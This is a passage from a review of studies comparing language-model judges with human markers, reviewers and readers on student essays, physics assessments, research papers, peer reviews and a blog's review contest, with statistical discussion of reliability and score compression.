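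These correlations do not show that padding an essay would raise its mark, because students who know more may also write more. On the school essays that Mathew and colleagues studied, the human raters seemed to reward length more than the models did. The models scored short, undeveloped essays higher than the human raters did, and they took more marks off long, well-developed essays for small spelling and grammar mistakes. Kucia and colleagues also found that models marked grammar more harshly than people did. A general bias towards long essays would not explain these results.

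### Physics questions, plots and essays

Models agree with markers much better when the work has features that anyone can check. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark several kinds of physics work at Durham University. On 771 answers to university exam questions, the models' rank correlations with the human markers ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 without the solutions. On 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 without the solutions and from 0.82 to 0.89 with them. Older OpenAI models had written all these answers, so students' own work might be harder to mark.

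Three of the models could also read images, and the researchers asked them to mark 1,400 plots from a laboratory course on a scale from 0 to 5. Their marks had rank correlations of between 0.84 and 0.91 with those of the human markers. The models saw the students' notebooks as well as the plots, and a good plot has visible features such as labelled axes and correct units.

To test how much the models relied on the solutions, the researchers then gave them false ones for the school and textbook questions, for example with the sign reversed or the answer multiplied by ten. The five models' combined mark was off by an average of 8% of the available marks with a correct solution, 13% with no solution and 32% with a false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had judged fully correct.

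The rank correlation of the combined marks fell much less, from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with a false one, so the models still mostly placed better answers above worse ones. Reporting only rank correlation would have hidden most of the false solution's effect.

The essays gave a very different result. Each student script contained five essays of about 300 words on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and five people marked every script. The models marked 55 scripts (275 essays) in three ways, first with no guidance, then with the course's marking guidance, and finally with that guidance plus five example scripts and their marks, chosen from across the range of human marks.

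| | Average mark | Standard deviation of marks | Average error of combined mark | Rank correlation of combined mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | | |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The examples brought the models' average mark close to the human average and cut their error by three quarters, but did not make the models any better at ranking the scripts by quality.

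The models' small error of 3.2 marks is no evidence that they could judge the essays. By a rough calculation from the human figures, someone who gave every script 66 would miss the average of the five markers by only about 2.3 marks. Nor can the models' error be fairly compared with the average difference of 6.8 marks between two human markers, because it is measured from the average of five markers and not from one person's mark.

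The low rank correlations are not good evidence that they couldn't, either. The average rank correlation between two human markers was only 0.054, and the intraclass correlation for one marker was 0.035. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such markers has a reliability of about 0.15, so even a perfect judge's marks would correlate with that average at only about 0.39. A fairly good judge, whose marks correlated at 0.5 with the scripts' true standing, would reach about 0.2. With 55 scripts, the margin of error is about ±0.26, so this judge's result could not be distinguished from random marking.

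Yeadon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They do not treat the result as evidence that models are inherently poor at judging essays, and they advise teachers to check whether human markers agree on a task before asking whether a model can mark it. Some of the scripts were AI-written, and the models differed consistently from the human markers on these. The humans gave them almost the same average mark as the students' scripts, while the models generally marked them lower. This difference would reduce agreement on the order of the scripts, whether the models or the humans were right.

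### Whether noise and local habits explain the disagreement

Examiners' marks contain random error, and they also follow local conventions that a model may have no information about. For example, Cambridge and Nottingham allow only 17 marks on the 100-point scale, while Manchester Metropolitan allows 32. Departments can also differ in how generously they mark or in what they expect from a good essay. Different expectations can lower the rank correlation as well as kappa.

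Models tend to use a narrower range of marks than examiners do, which is known as score compression. In OpRaise's data, the standard deviation of a model's marks was between 0.47 and 0.82 times that of the examiners' marks, depending on the model and the university. Corsi and colleagues found that, on average, the ensemble marked work that had failed or earned a Third about 12 marks too high, and work that had earned a First about 12 marks too low. Local habits do not easily explain this pattern, because a generous or strict department would shift all the marks in the same direction.

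Noise in the examiners' marks can produce a similar pattern, however. An essay that gets 80 from one examiner probably had some luck, so a second examiner would on average give it less. The reverse is true of an essay that gets 45. Even a perfect judge would therefore seem to mark the highest-scoring essays too low and the lowest-scoring ones too high.

The expected size of this effect depends on the reliability of the examiners' marks, R. If a judge gave every essay its true mark, two essays that the examiners placed ten marks apart would differ by 10R on average in the judge's marks. The standard deviation of the judge's marks would be √R times that of the examiners' marks.

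If the examiners' reliability is between 0.47 and 0.93, a perfect judge would put those two essays 4.7 to 9.3 marks apart. Corsi and colleagues' models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. Random errors by the models would not shrink this gap on average, so the models must have responded too weakly to real differences between essays. Even at the lowest reliability, a real difference of ten marks changed the models' marks by only about six. Noise in the examiners' marks could explain the whole shortfall only if their reliability were below about 0.3.

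The narrower spread is less conclusive, because even a perfect judge's scores would have a standard deviation between 0.69 and 0.96 times that of the examiners' scores. OpRaise's lowest figure is well below that range, but its highest is within it.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found much stronger compression when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria, with four ways of prompting. The models' average overall marks looked reasonable, ranging from about 4 marks below the human average to 7 above it. But the models would be expected to give about 66 to an essay that humans marked at 50, and about 67 to one that humans marked at 80.

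A difference of 30 marks between two essays shrinks to about one when the models mark them, so Kay and colleagues' suggestion that the models broadly recognise better and weaker essays seems generous. Showing the models human marks, with or without feedback, brought only modest and inconsistent improvements. Marks were highest and most compressed when the models marked all the essays in one long chat with only the rubric.

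Luck in the marking could explain a slope that flat only if the human marks contained almost no information about the bioscience essays. Luck probably did play a larger part in the extreme marks than it would in a random sample, because only one person marked each essay and the researchers chose essays from across the whole range of marks.

Compression also appears where human raters agree well. Mathew and colleagues found it on the school essays on which two human raters had agreed with a kappa of 0.72, although where it appeared on the scale varied between models. They read some of the essays with the largest disagreements and found that the models often gave weak essays credit for addressing the question and marked down excellent ones for small language errors that the human raters had overlooked. Compression may come partly from these different criteria, as well as from avoiding extreme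 marks. The models in that study were weaker than the ones OpRaise used, so the amount of compression may differ in the stronger models.

A model that compresses its marks may still be able to tell good work from bad. On the Durham plots, the standard deviation of the models' marks was 15.0 percentage points, compared with 21.8 for the human markers, yet the models ordered the plots very well. Compression can also keep the average error down. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the ensemble's marks to match the examiners' spread, the average error increased. Pairwise comparison, which the company No More Marking uses in schools, avoids compression.

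At Manchester, the main weakness was that the models ranked the work differently from the examiners. Compressing the marks into a narrower range cannot explain this, because it leaves their order unchanged. The models may have judged the work poorly, or the examiners may have been inconsistent or valued something the models did not assess. A second set of human marks would help to distinguish between these explanations.

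Studies with several human raters can make a fairer comparison by checking whether a model agrees with the raters as well as another person would. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compared models with two graders on national exam essays and found that the models' errors were often within the range of human variation. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) replaced one human rater with a model on tasks in economics and medical education. On 91 of the 103 criteria, agreement within the group did not fall.

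That is good evidence that a model can replace one rater when the criteria are specific, but weaker evidence that models can replace more than one. When the researchers replaced two people with models, the models tended to agree with each other more than the human raters did, which can raise the group's agreement without making its marks more accurate.

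## Agreement with experts on research papers

Experts agree less about research papers than about student essays, so it is harder to tell whether a model has judged a paper well. Judging papers also takes two abilities, scoring and reviewing. Scoring means giving a paper the mark that experts would give it, which matters when a funder or university has to rank research. Reviewing means writing comments that help the authors improve the paper or help an editor see what is wrong with it. A model could score papers well but write unhelpful comments, or find a paper's real weaknesses but misjudge how serious they are. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argue that agreement on scores never shows whether a model's criticisms are useful.

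### The missing REF scores

Most of the evidence on scoring comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research. Its results determine how universities share seven years of block grants. In the 2021 round, 1,120 experts, most of them senior professors, assessed journal articles and other work in 34 fields. Usually two experts read each article and agreed on a score for its originality, significance and rigour, from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading).

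These scores would be ideal for testing a model judge, but they no longer exist for individual articles. The public record shows only what percentage of a department's work received each score. The usual workaround, described in *Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2026), is to give every article its department's mean score. If 90% of a department's articles got 4* and 10% got 3*, each counts as 3.9. A good judge should then tend to give higher scores to articles from departments with higher means.

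This stand-in limits how high the correlation can go, because every department produces some articles that are better than others. Suppose a field has two departments of equal size:

| | Articles at 4* | Articles at 3* | Articles at 2* | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.4 |
| Department B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.9 |

Only 11.8% of the variation in article scores comes from the difference between the departments. The rest is variation within each department, which is lost when department means replace article scores. Even a judge that gave every article its exact REF score would correlate with the department means at only √0.118, or about 0.34. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with the real ones would reach 0.17, provided that its errors were unrelated to the department.

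If the errors do depend on the department, the stand-in can make a judge look better than it is. A model that identified each article's department and gave the article that department's mean would have a correlation of 1 without distinguishing between any two articles from the same department. Thelwall and Mohammadi warn of less extreme cases, such as a model that favours a writing style or type of method common in some departments.

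The method is therefore better for comparing judges than for measuring how good any of them is. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) used department means to compare ways of extracting a score from a model. It defends this choice by arguing that the means vary enough and that no other large set of expert scores covers all of science.

### From 51 articles to 34 fields

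In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) rated 51 of his own articles by the REF criteria, including some that journals had rejected or that he had never submitted. He had ChatGPT-4 score each article 15 times. Scores from a single run correlated with his own at 0.28 on average, and scores averaged over all 15 runs correlated at 0.51.

A gain of that size implies, by the formula for averaging correlated judges, that two runs correlated with each other at only about 0.26, so most of the variation in a single run's scores was random. Averaging more runs would have helped little, since even an unlimited number would have raised the correlation to only about 0.56. When Thelwall left out his weakest articles, the correlation fell to 0.20, so much of the agreement came from separating poor articles from good ones.

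A researcher's opinion of his own work is weak evidence, and ChatGPT-4 is long out of date, but later work has also found that averaging helps. Thelwall and Mohammadi tested it on 2,780 articles in six health and life science fields, and the mean of five runs did better than a single run in all 16 comparisons. They also found that medium-sized models anyone can download did about as well as ChatGPT-4o mini, and that models trained to reason step by step had no clear advantage. They suggest that the titles and abstracts, which were all the models saw, may contain too little to reason about.

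Agreement varies widely between fields. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o mini's scores with department means for up to 200 articles in each of 34 fields. The correlation was −0.12 in clinical medicine, 0.08 in philosophy and 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. With 200 articles the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the two lowest figures are compatible with no relationship.

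The psychology figure is suspiciously high. A perfect judge could reach 0.78 only if about 61% of the variation in article scores lay between departments. The departments in the sample may have had unusually different scores, or the model may have responded to signs of the department as well as to the quality of the article. Thelwall and Yaghi mention that the REF results are public, so ChatGPT might have seen them in training. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, consider this unlikely. A model would have to combine two spreadsheets to link an article to its department's scores, and earlier tests found that ChatGPT can rarely identify an article's department from its title and abstract. Even without copying the scores, a model could favour the topics and methods of strong departments.

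The results by field are also a poor guide to which subjects models judge best. The highest possible correlation depends on how much departments differ, which varies by field. Philosophy might have a low figure because its departments are similar, because philosophers value things the model missed, or both.

Citation counts make a better benchmark, because department means, the stand-in for expert scores, limit both measures. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) compared the two on 107,212 articles. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o mini tracked the department means better than citation rates did in most fields, though not in physics. A model that outperforms citations may still fall well short of an expert, but it can score an article on the day it appears, when it has no citations. The 2026 journal version, *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align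 more closely with research quality*, adds ChatGPT-5 mini, and the average of all three models gave the best ranking.

Correlations are much higher for the statements that departments submit to the REF about their research environment, each of which gets its own score from the experts. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o mini's scores typically correlated with the experts' at 0.65 to 0.80 within a field, though there was no significant relationship in classics. Higher correlations would be expected here if using department scores as a stand-in for article scores had understated the agreement on articles. But judging a description of a department is a different task from judging an article, and a model may recognise a famous university from its statement.

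### Studies with a score for each paper

A few studies have expert scores for individual papers, so they don't need a stand-in for them. The most informative, *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), uses evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to assess working papers in economics and social science. The experts rate each paper from 0 to 100 overall and on six narrower criteria. The researchers gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers in full with the same rubric, and compared its ratings with the experts' on 45 of them.

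GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average of the experts. Each paper had only about two experts, who agreed with each other at 0.43. Klotzbücher and colleagues corrected for the averaging, which matters here as it did for the Indian ratings, and estimated a correlation of 0.44 between the model and a single expert. Applying the same correction to their other criteria gives the following figures:

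| | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and one expert (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.09 |

On this measure, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. It may have done better than another expert on advancing knowledge and global relevance, where the experts hardly agreed with each other. One would expect this if the model had learned a consensus that individual experts apply inconsistently. But with so few papers, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for agreement between two experts on the overall rating runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

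The result also depends on ignoring the size of the gaps between ratings. The Pearson correlation, which takes those gaps into account, was 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. When the experts rated a paper very high or very low, the model usually rated it closer to the middle. GPT-5 Pro thus seems to have ranked the papers about as well as a second expert, but to have been worse at showing which few stood far apart from the rest. The sample was also limited to papers that The Unjournal had selected for evaluation, and the model may have seen some of them, or discussions of them, during training.

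Klotzbücher and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, how many of the experts' main concerns GPT-5 Pro had raised in its reviews. GPT-5 Pro had raised nearly all of them on some papers but missed important ones on others. A model's rating and its reasons can evidently differ in quality, even when both come from the same reading of a paper.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), a smaller study with similar findings, compared models' scores with a department's internal ratings of 58 information science articles. ChatGPT's scores correlated moderately with the ratings, and Gemini's correlated more weakly. The models' comments were broadly plausible, but often general and sometimes only loosely connected to the scores they accompanied.

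Agreement with peer reviewers' verdicts is less consistent. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) cites research in which ChatGPT's evaluations correlated strongly with peer review outcomes at some venues and hardly at all at others. Such differences are hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the reviewers were. At NeurIPS, two committees' average scores correlated at 0.58, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with one committee's at only about 0.76.

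### Why the abstract seems to be enough

Most of the REF studies give the model only an article's title and abstract. In *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (2024), Thelwall got better estimates from titles and abstracts than from full texts or from titles alone. Later studies have mostly found little difference between abstracts and full texts. This is odd, because a human expert would need to read a study's methods to judge its rigour.

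According to Thelwall's *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT guesses a suitable score, perhaps by comparing the definition of quality with the article's summary of itself, rather than really evaluating the research. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) offers the more generous explanation that an abstract contains a study's main claims and the extra detail in the full text distracts current models. The two explanations are compatible, since both imply that the models made little use of the evidence in the body of the paper.

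Results with full texts support this. In the study of 58 articles, the full text tended to raise ChatGPT's scores without bringing them closer to the experts'. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) also found generally higher scores for health and life science articles when models had the full text, and a change in which topics scored well. It suggests that models may not understand complicated methods and may assume they are good because an article describes them at length.

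Still, the tests that found no benefit from full texts may have missed one. With 58 articles, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.26, enough to hide a considerable improvement. Using department means in place of real scores could also hide one. In the two-department example, if a judge's correlation with the real scores rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its correlation with the department means would rise only from 0.17 to 0.21. The early tests also used models much weaker than today's.

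The abstract is not enough for reviewing a paper. When ChatGPT had only the abstracts of the 58 articles, it sometimes criticised the articles for limitations that their full text had dealt with.

### Complicated prose and high scores

If models rely on abstracts, how an abstract is written could affect the score. Kousha and Thelwall examined this with 99,277 REF articles. Their main measure of the abstracts' complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

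ChatGPT's scores rose with the grade level in 23 of the 34 fields. The department means rose with it in only nine and fell in six others, including politics, education and several humanities subjects. Longer words went with higher ChatGPT scores in 28 fields, but with higher department means in 11.

The relationship between abstract length and ChatGPT's scores varied by field. Longer abstracts tended to score higher in 22 fields and lower in seven. In clinical medicine, high-scoring abstracts tended to be short and hard to read.

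Using department means in place of the experts' scores exaggerates the difference between ChatGPT and the experts, because it weakens any link between an abstract's style and the experts' scores. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge in the accepted version of their paper that this may explain the gap in some fields, so they also used 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields, which Thelwall had rated individually. In clinical medicine, the abstracts' grade level correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with Thelwall's. In public health, the figures were 0.22 and 0.04.

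Thelwall's ratings also contain noise, but noise could explain the whole gap in clinical medicine only if their reliability were about 0.14, less than half of what Bornmann and colleagues found for a single journal reviewer. A difference in taste is harder to rule out. Thelwall is not an expert in any of the six fields and may like plain abstracts more than a medical professor would.

This gives some support to the view that models judge partly by surface features. It doesn't support the stronger claim that they judge by little else, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ChatGPT's ranking. As with essay length, the correlation also doesn't show that rewriting an abstract in longer words would raise its score. Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier work in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to tourism papers with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys.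 That could be a bias, but experts may well have the same preference.

### Claude's reviews against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) tested whether a model's comments would help an author, which none of the REF studies did. It compared them with strong human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. The experts have to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice, and good work is likely to earn them another paid review. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

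The researchers used all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper in two ways. In one, it had only the paper and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews, so the judge and the AI reviewer came from different companies. It ranked each pair overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, skipping any that did not apply to the paper. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

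Claude's review won overall in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the verdict changed with the order of the reviews. Claude's reviews were ahead in at least 87% of pairs in each area, according to King and Worthington's summary. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs, without being told which reviews were by a model, and preferred Claude's in 26 of the 30 judgements.

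A model may favor another model's prose, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that Claude's reviews kept their lead, and that they also kept it when the paired reviews were similar in length. GPT-5.5 had made its overall choices without seeing the papers. When the researchers supplied the full manuscripts, it still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 pairs.

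The researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, since a fluent review can be wrong. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that a claim was judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the version of Claude without web access, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviewers. This may be the study's most important result, because accuracy depends much less on a judge's idea of a good review.

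These checks make a simple preference for AI prose an unlikely explanation, but the two models may still share a standard for what a good review should contain, such as a comment on every part of the paper. If GPT-5.5 had chosen Claude's reviews as often as the editors did, it would have preferred the human review about 18 times in 134, but it never did so consistently. The editors' four dissenting judgements could be due to chance, but such a one-sided result suggests that GPT-5.5 was responding to something that nearly all of Claude's reviews had and the human ones lacked. This could plausibly be thoroughness, which the instructions asked for.

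*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several other criticisms, including that the sample had few qualitative papers, that a model drew up the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The choice of areas has little bearing on the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made from the two reviews alone. The editors' possible lack of expertise is more serious because they had not read the manuscripts either, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was right. King and Worthington disclosed that they helped create and run rapidPeer.

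The study is good evidence that a 2026 model can write more thorough and more accurate comments on a draft than a well-paid expert, at least in the social sciences. Neither Claude nor the human reviewers had to rate the papers or decide which ones deserved journal publication, so the study does not test scoring. The researchers also did not measure whether the comments improved the papers. Turner argues that models may now be able to do much of the work of improving papers, but that an accountable editor should still decide what to publish.

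### Conflicting results from two journals

King and Worthington cite two other 2026 comparisons, whose results seem to conflict. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews were by models.

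The *BMJ Open* study examined the points that reviewers made, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of each review. A review can do well on an editor's criteria and still add little to what another model's review would contain. Klotzbücher and colleagues note that the AI reviews at *BMJ Open* covered a narrower range of themes and focused less on interpretation and originality. An editor who wants a variety of opinions on a paper could therefore lose some of that variety by replacing all the human reviewers, even if each AI review were better than each human one. The AAAI-26 conference instead added one AI review to the human reviews of each paper.

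The size of a model's advantage also depends on which human reviewer it is compared with. CMU's researchers had expert scientists judge every criticism in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2's full reviews matched or exceeded those of the paper's top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. Claude's win at Harvard was nearly unanimous, but Claude is a newer model than GPT-5.2 and was usually compared with a paper's only human reviewer.

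## Agreement with readers and professional writers on stories and essays

A story or personal essay contains few mistakes that a judge can verify, so a model's measured agreement with people depends heavily on whose taste a study uses as the standard. Some studies use ordinary readers, while others use people trained in writing. Close agreement with one group is weak evidence of agreement with the other.

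### A review contest on a blog

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander runs a yearly review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 entrants could review anything except a book. The blog's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) lists pieces on Joan of Arc, martial arts and a father's instant mashed potatoes. Readers' ratings decided which entries became finalists or honourable mentions.

In June 2026, philosophybear tested how well two of Anthropic's models could reproduce the readers' ranking. The sample had 57 entries, nearly all under 8,000 words: five finalists, two honourable mentions, 30 from the published list of runners-up, and 20 picked at random from the rest.

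Claude Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, read two entries at a time and scored each from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a typical, competent entry. Each entry appeared in ten pairings, each with a different entry, and was shown first in five and second in five. An entry's final score was the mean of its ten scores. Claude Opus, the larger model, then scored the same pairings.

This method combines scoring with pairwise comparison. Philosophybear had first asked the model only which entry was better, but it was too biased towards whichever came first. Asking for scores kept more information, and the rival entry gave the model a standard to score against.

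The average of the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. If scores follow roughly a normal distribution, the models would put two randomly chosen entries in the readers' order about 78% of the time. Their top five included four of the five finalists, which would happen in about one in 16,000 random orderings. The models ranked the other finalist, about taking part in early drug trials, 19th. Philosophybear suggests that the topic appealed to the blog's readers because many of them have a medical background.

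The models' agreement with readers doesn't seem to come from rewarding polish. Philosophybear measured sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary, and found almost no relationship with either the models' scores or the readers'. With 57 entries, a correlation below about 0.26 could go unnoticed. But if sentence length correlated at 0.26 with both rankings, that would make the rankings correlate with each other at only about 0.07. The models must have responded mostly to something else that readers also cared about.

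### Averaging two models with different tastes

Opus matched the readers slightly less well than Haiku did, yet philosophybear reports that averaging the two greatly increased the correlation. A gain like that requires the models to make different mistakes. If two judges each correlate with the readers at c and with each other at q, the average of their scores correlates with the readers at:

c × √(2 / (1 + q))

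This assumes that both judges' scores have the same spread. The average does about 15% better than either judge if q is 0.5, but less than 3% better if q is 0.9.

The two models differed most over entries that broke with the normal form of a review or had a strange premise, such as reviewing a religion as if it were a consumer product. Combined ratings of these two qualities correlated at 0.62 with the gap between Opus's and Haiku's verdicts. Experiments with form made Opus's verdicts more favorable but had little effect on Haiku's. The readers were closer to Haiku on form but closer to Opus on strange premises, so averaging the two models' verdicts could cancel some of each model's error.

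Philosophybear decided to average the models' judgments only after seeing how each model had done alone, and tested many features of the essays on a small sample. Both the gain from averaging and the explanation for it need to be replicated on new essays.

### Asking for a prediction of the votes

When Opus predicted how well each entry would do with Astral Codex Ten readers instead of judging its quality, the correlation with the readers' ranking rose to 0.82. The improvement over its quality scores was uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.1.

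The new prompt also instructed Opus to write about 120 words on each entry's likely reception before scoring it, whereas the quality prompt called only for scores. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra reasoning rather than the change of question.

A prediction can still draw on useful information that a judgement of quality leaves out, such as a readership's interest in medicine. But it can also reflect the audience's reputation, which may be inaccurate. Opus's predictions correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an entry's content was, but neither the readers' ranking nor Opus's quality scores showed such a relationship. The prompt called the readers "rationalist-adjacent", which may have suggested a more masculine readership than the blog has.

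A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the predictions, so the stereotype could make them somewhat less accurate without cancelling the benefit of knowing the audience. If the readers were indifferent to this quality, removing its influence would raise the correlation from 0.82 to about 0.88. But the sample is too small to measure the bias well. The 95% interval around 0.35 runs from about 0.10 to 0.56, and this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

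Philosophybear suspects that the predictions match the votes better but are a worse measure of what an essay deserves. That seems plausible, because a writer could lose marks over a preference the readers don't have.

### How many readers the model is worth

A different group of voters would have produced a slightly different ranking, so philosophybear corrected the correlation for this noise, which raised it from 0.76 to 0.80. The calculation was based on the assumptions that 32 people voted on each entry and that a single reader's reliability was 0.5.

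Those assumptions give 0.77, not 0.80. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of 32 such readers has a reliability of 0.97, and 0.76 divided by the square root of 0.97 is 0.77. To reach 0.80, one reader's reliability would have to be about 0.22.

The difference between 0.77 and 0.80 hardly matters, but the assumed reliability strongly affects another of philosophybear's claims, that Opus's predictions are about as informative as eight randomly chosen readers for guessing how tens of thousands of people would rate an essay. This claim is about the version that predicted votes, not the average of Haiku and Opus.

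Suppose that one reader's reliability is r and that the model's corrected correlation is ρ. The number of readers whose average would do as well as the model is:

k = ρ²(1 − r) / (r(1 − ρ²))

| Reliability of one reader | Haiku and Opus averaged: corrected correlation | Equivalent readers | Opus predicting votes: corrected correlation | Equivalent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
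| 0.34 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 0.84 | 4.8 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 6.3 | 0.86 | 10 |

With the stated reliability of 0.5, the model's predictions are about as informative as two readers' judgments. They would match eight readers only if the reliability were about 0.25. Lower reliability makes the model look better mainly because each reader's judgment is then less informative.

The lower values are more believable. Philosophybear also suspects that 0.5 is too high. The 0.34 in the table is Bornmann and colleagues' average for journal reviewers, and single grant reviews were even less reliable. Blog readers probably don't agree with each other more than specialists do, although contest entries may differ more in quality than grant applications. A reasonable guess is five to ten readers for the predictions and three to six for the quality scores.

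The number of voters is uncertain too. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten worked out the smallest number of votes that could produce some of the published averages, which have 14 decimal places. The results included 38, 45, 75, 77 and 101. The commenter singled out some of these for being high, but they are all minimums, and the average number of voters may well have been above 32. With 60 voters and a reliability of 0.22, the predictions would be worth about nine readers instead of ten.

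In every row of the table, both versions predict the crowd's verdict better than a single reader would. This result doesn't depend on the disputed assumption, but outperforming one reader is not a demanding test.

### What could have distorted the contest result

philosophybear had exact ranks for only 30 of the 57 entries. The five finalists, the two honourable mentions and the 20 lowest entries formed three bands with no order inside them, so a statistical model had to allow for every possible order within each band. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the language models could order the best entries, or the worst ones, among themselves. Even with exact ranks for all 57 entries, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.76 would be about 0.62 to 0.85. None of the contest's three winners was in the sample, because two were too long and the author of the other had withdrawn it.

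After the first analysis, philosophybear found that the file for one entry contained four essays joined together, and that 13 others had similar faults or missing text. Philosophybear reran those entries and later dropped two more faulty ones. Any remaining faults would probably lower the correlation.

A more serious worry is that the contest's results had been public since 2025, so they could have been in the models' training data. Philosophybear thinks this unlikely, since the entries were hard for automated programs to collect and Opus's reasoning never mentioned the results. But the blog had also published the finalists, so those entries are the most likely to have been in the training data, and the success in finding four of the five depends on them. Philosophybear plans to repeat the test on a contest whose results don't exist yet.

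The readers' ratings are an imperfect measure even of what readers like. People chose which entries to rate, so those who rated a review of an online casino, for example, may already have been interested in gambling. Astral Codex Ten gave one essay an honourable mention because so many people had chosen to rate it. Some entrants also get friends to vote for them, against the rules. These readers were not experts, so the contest shows that models can match one blog's audience, but not whether professional writers would agree.

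### Pairs of competent texts

Model judges have done far worse on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts that *Beyond Correctness* introduced in October 2025. Their average accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than guessing, while the contest result corresponds to about 78%.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. Twenty language models wrote all the texts, which included poems, stories, speeches and advertisements in English or Chinese. An automatic filter removed the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors, contradicted the facts or ignored the request. Annotators scored the rest from 0 for an elementary text to 3 for one that was original and good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths did not differ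 too much.

In the contest, a model could do well by noticing that one entry was confused or badly written. In WritingPreferenceBench, both texts are usually competent, and the judge has to tell an original text from a predictable one. This is harder for a model, but the annotators saw a clear difference between the texts. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.6.

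Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the low average either. One small model trained to predict preferences chose the preferred English text 81.8% of the time, which no judge could do if the labels were mostly noise. The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives 81.8% as the accuracy of this whole type of model, but it is the best result of three such models, which averaged 67% in English.

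Scores also varied widely around the average of 53.9%. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% in English, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42% in Chinese. Random guessing on 600 pairs would almost never score that low, so o3 must have consistently preferred something the annotators disliked.

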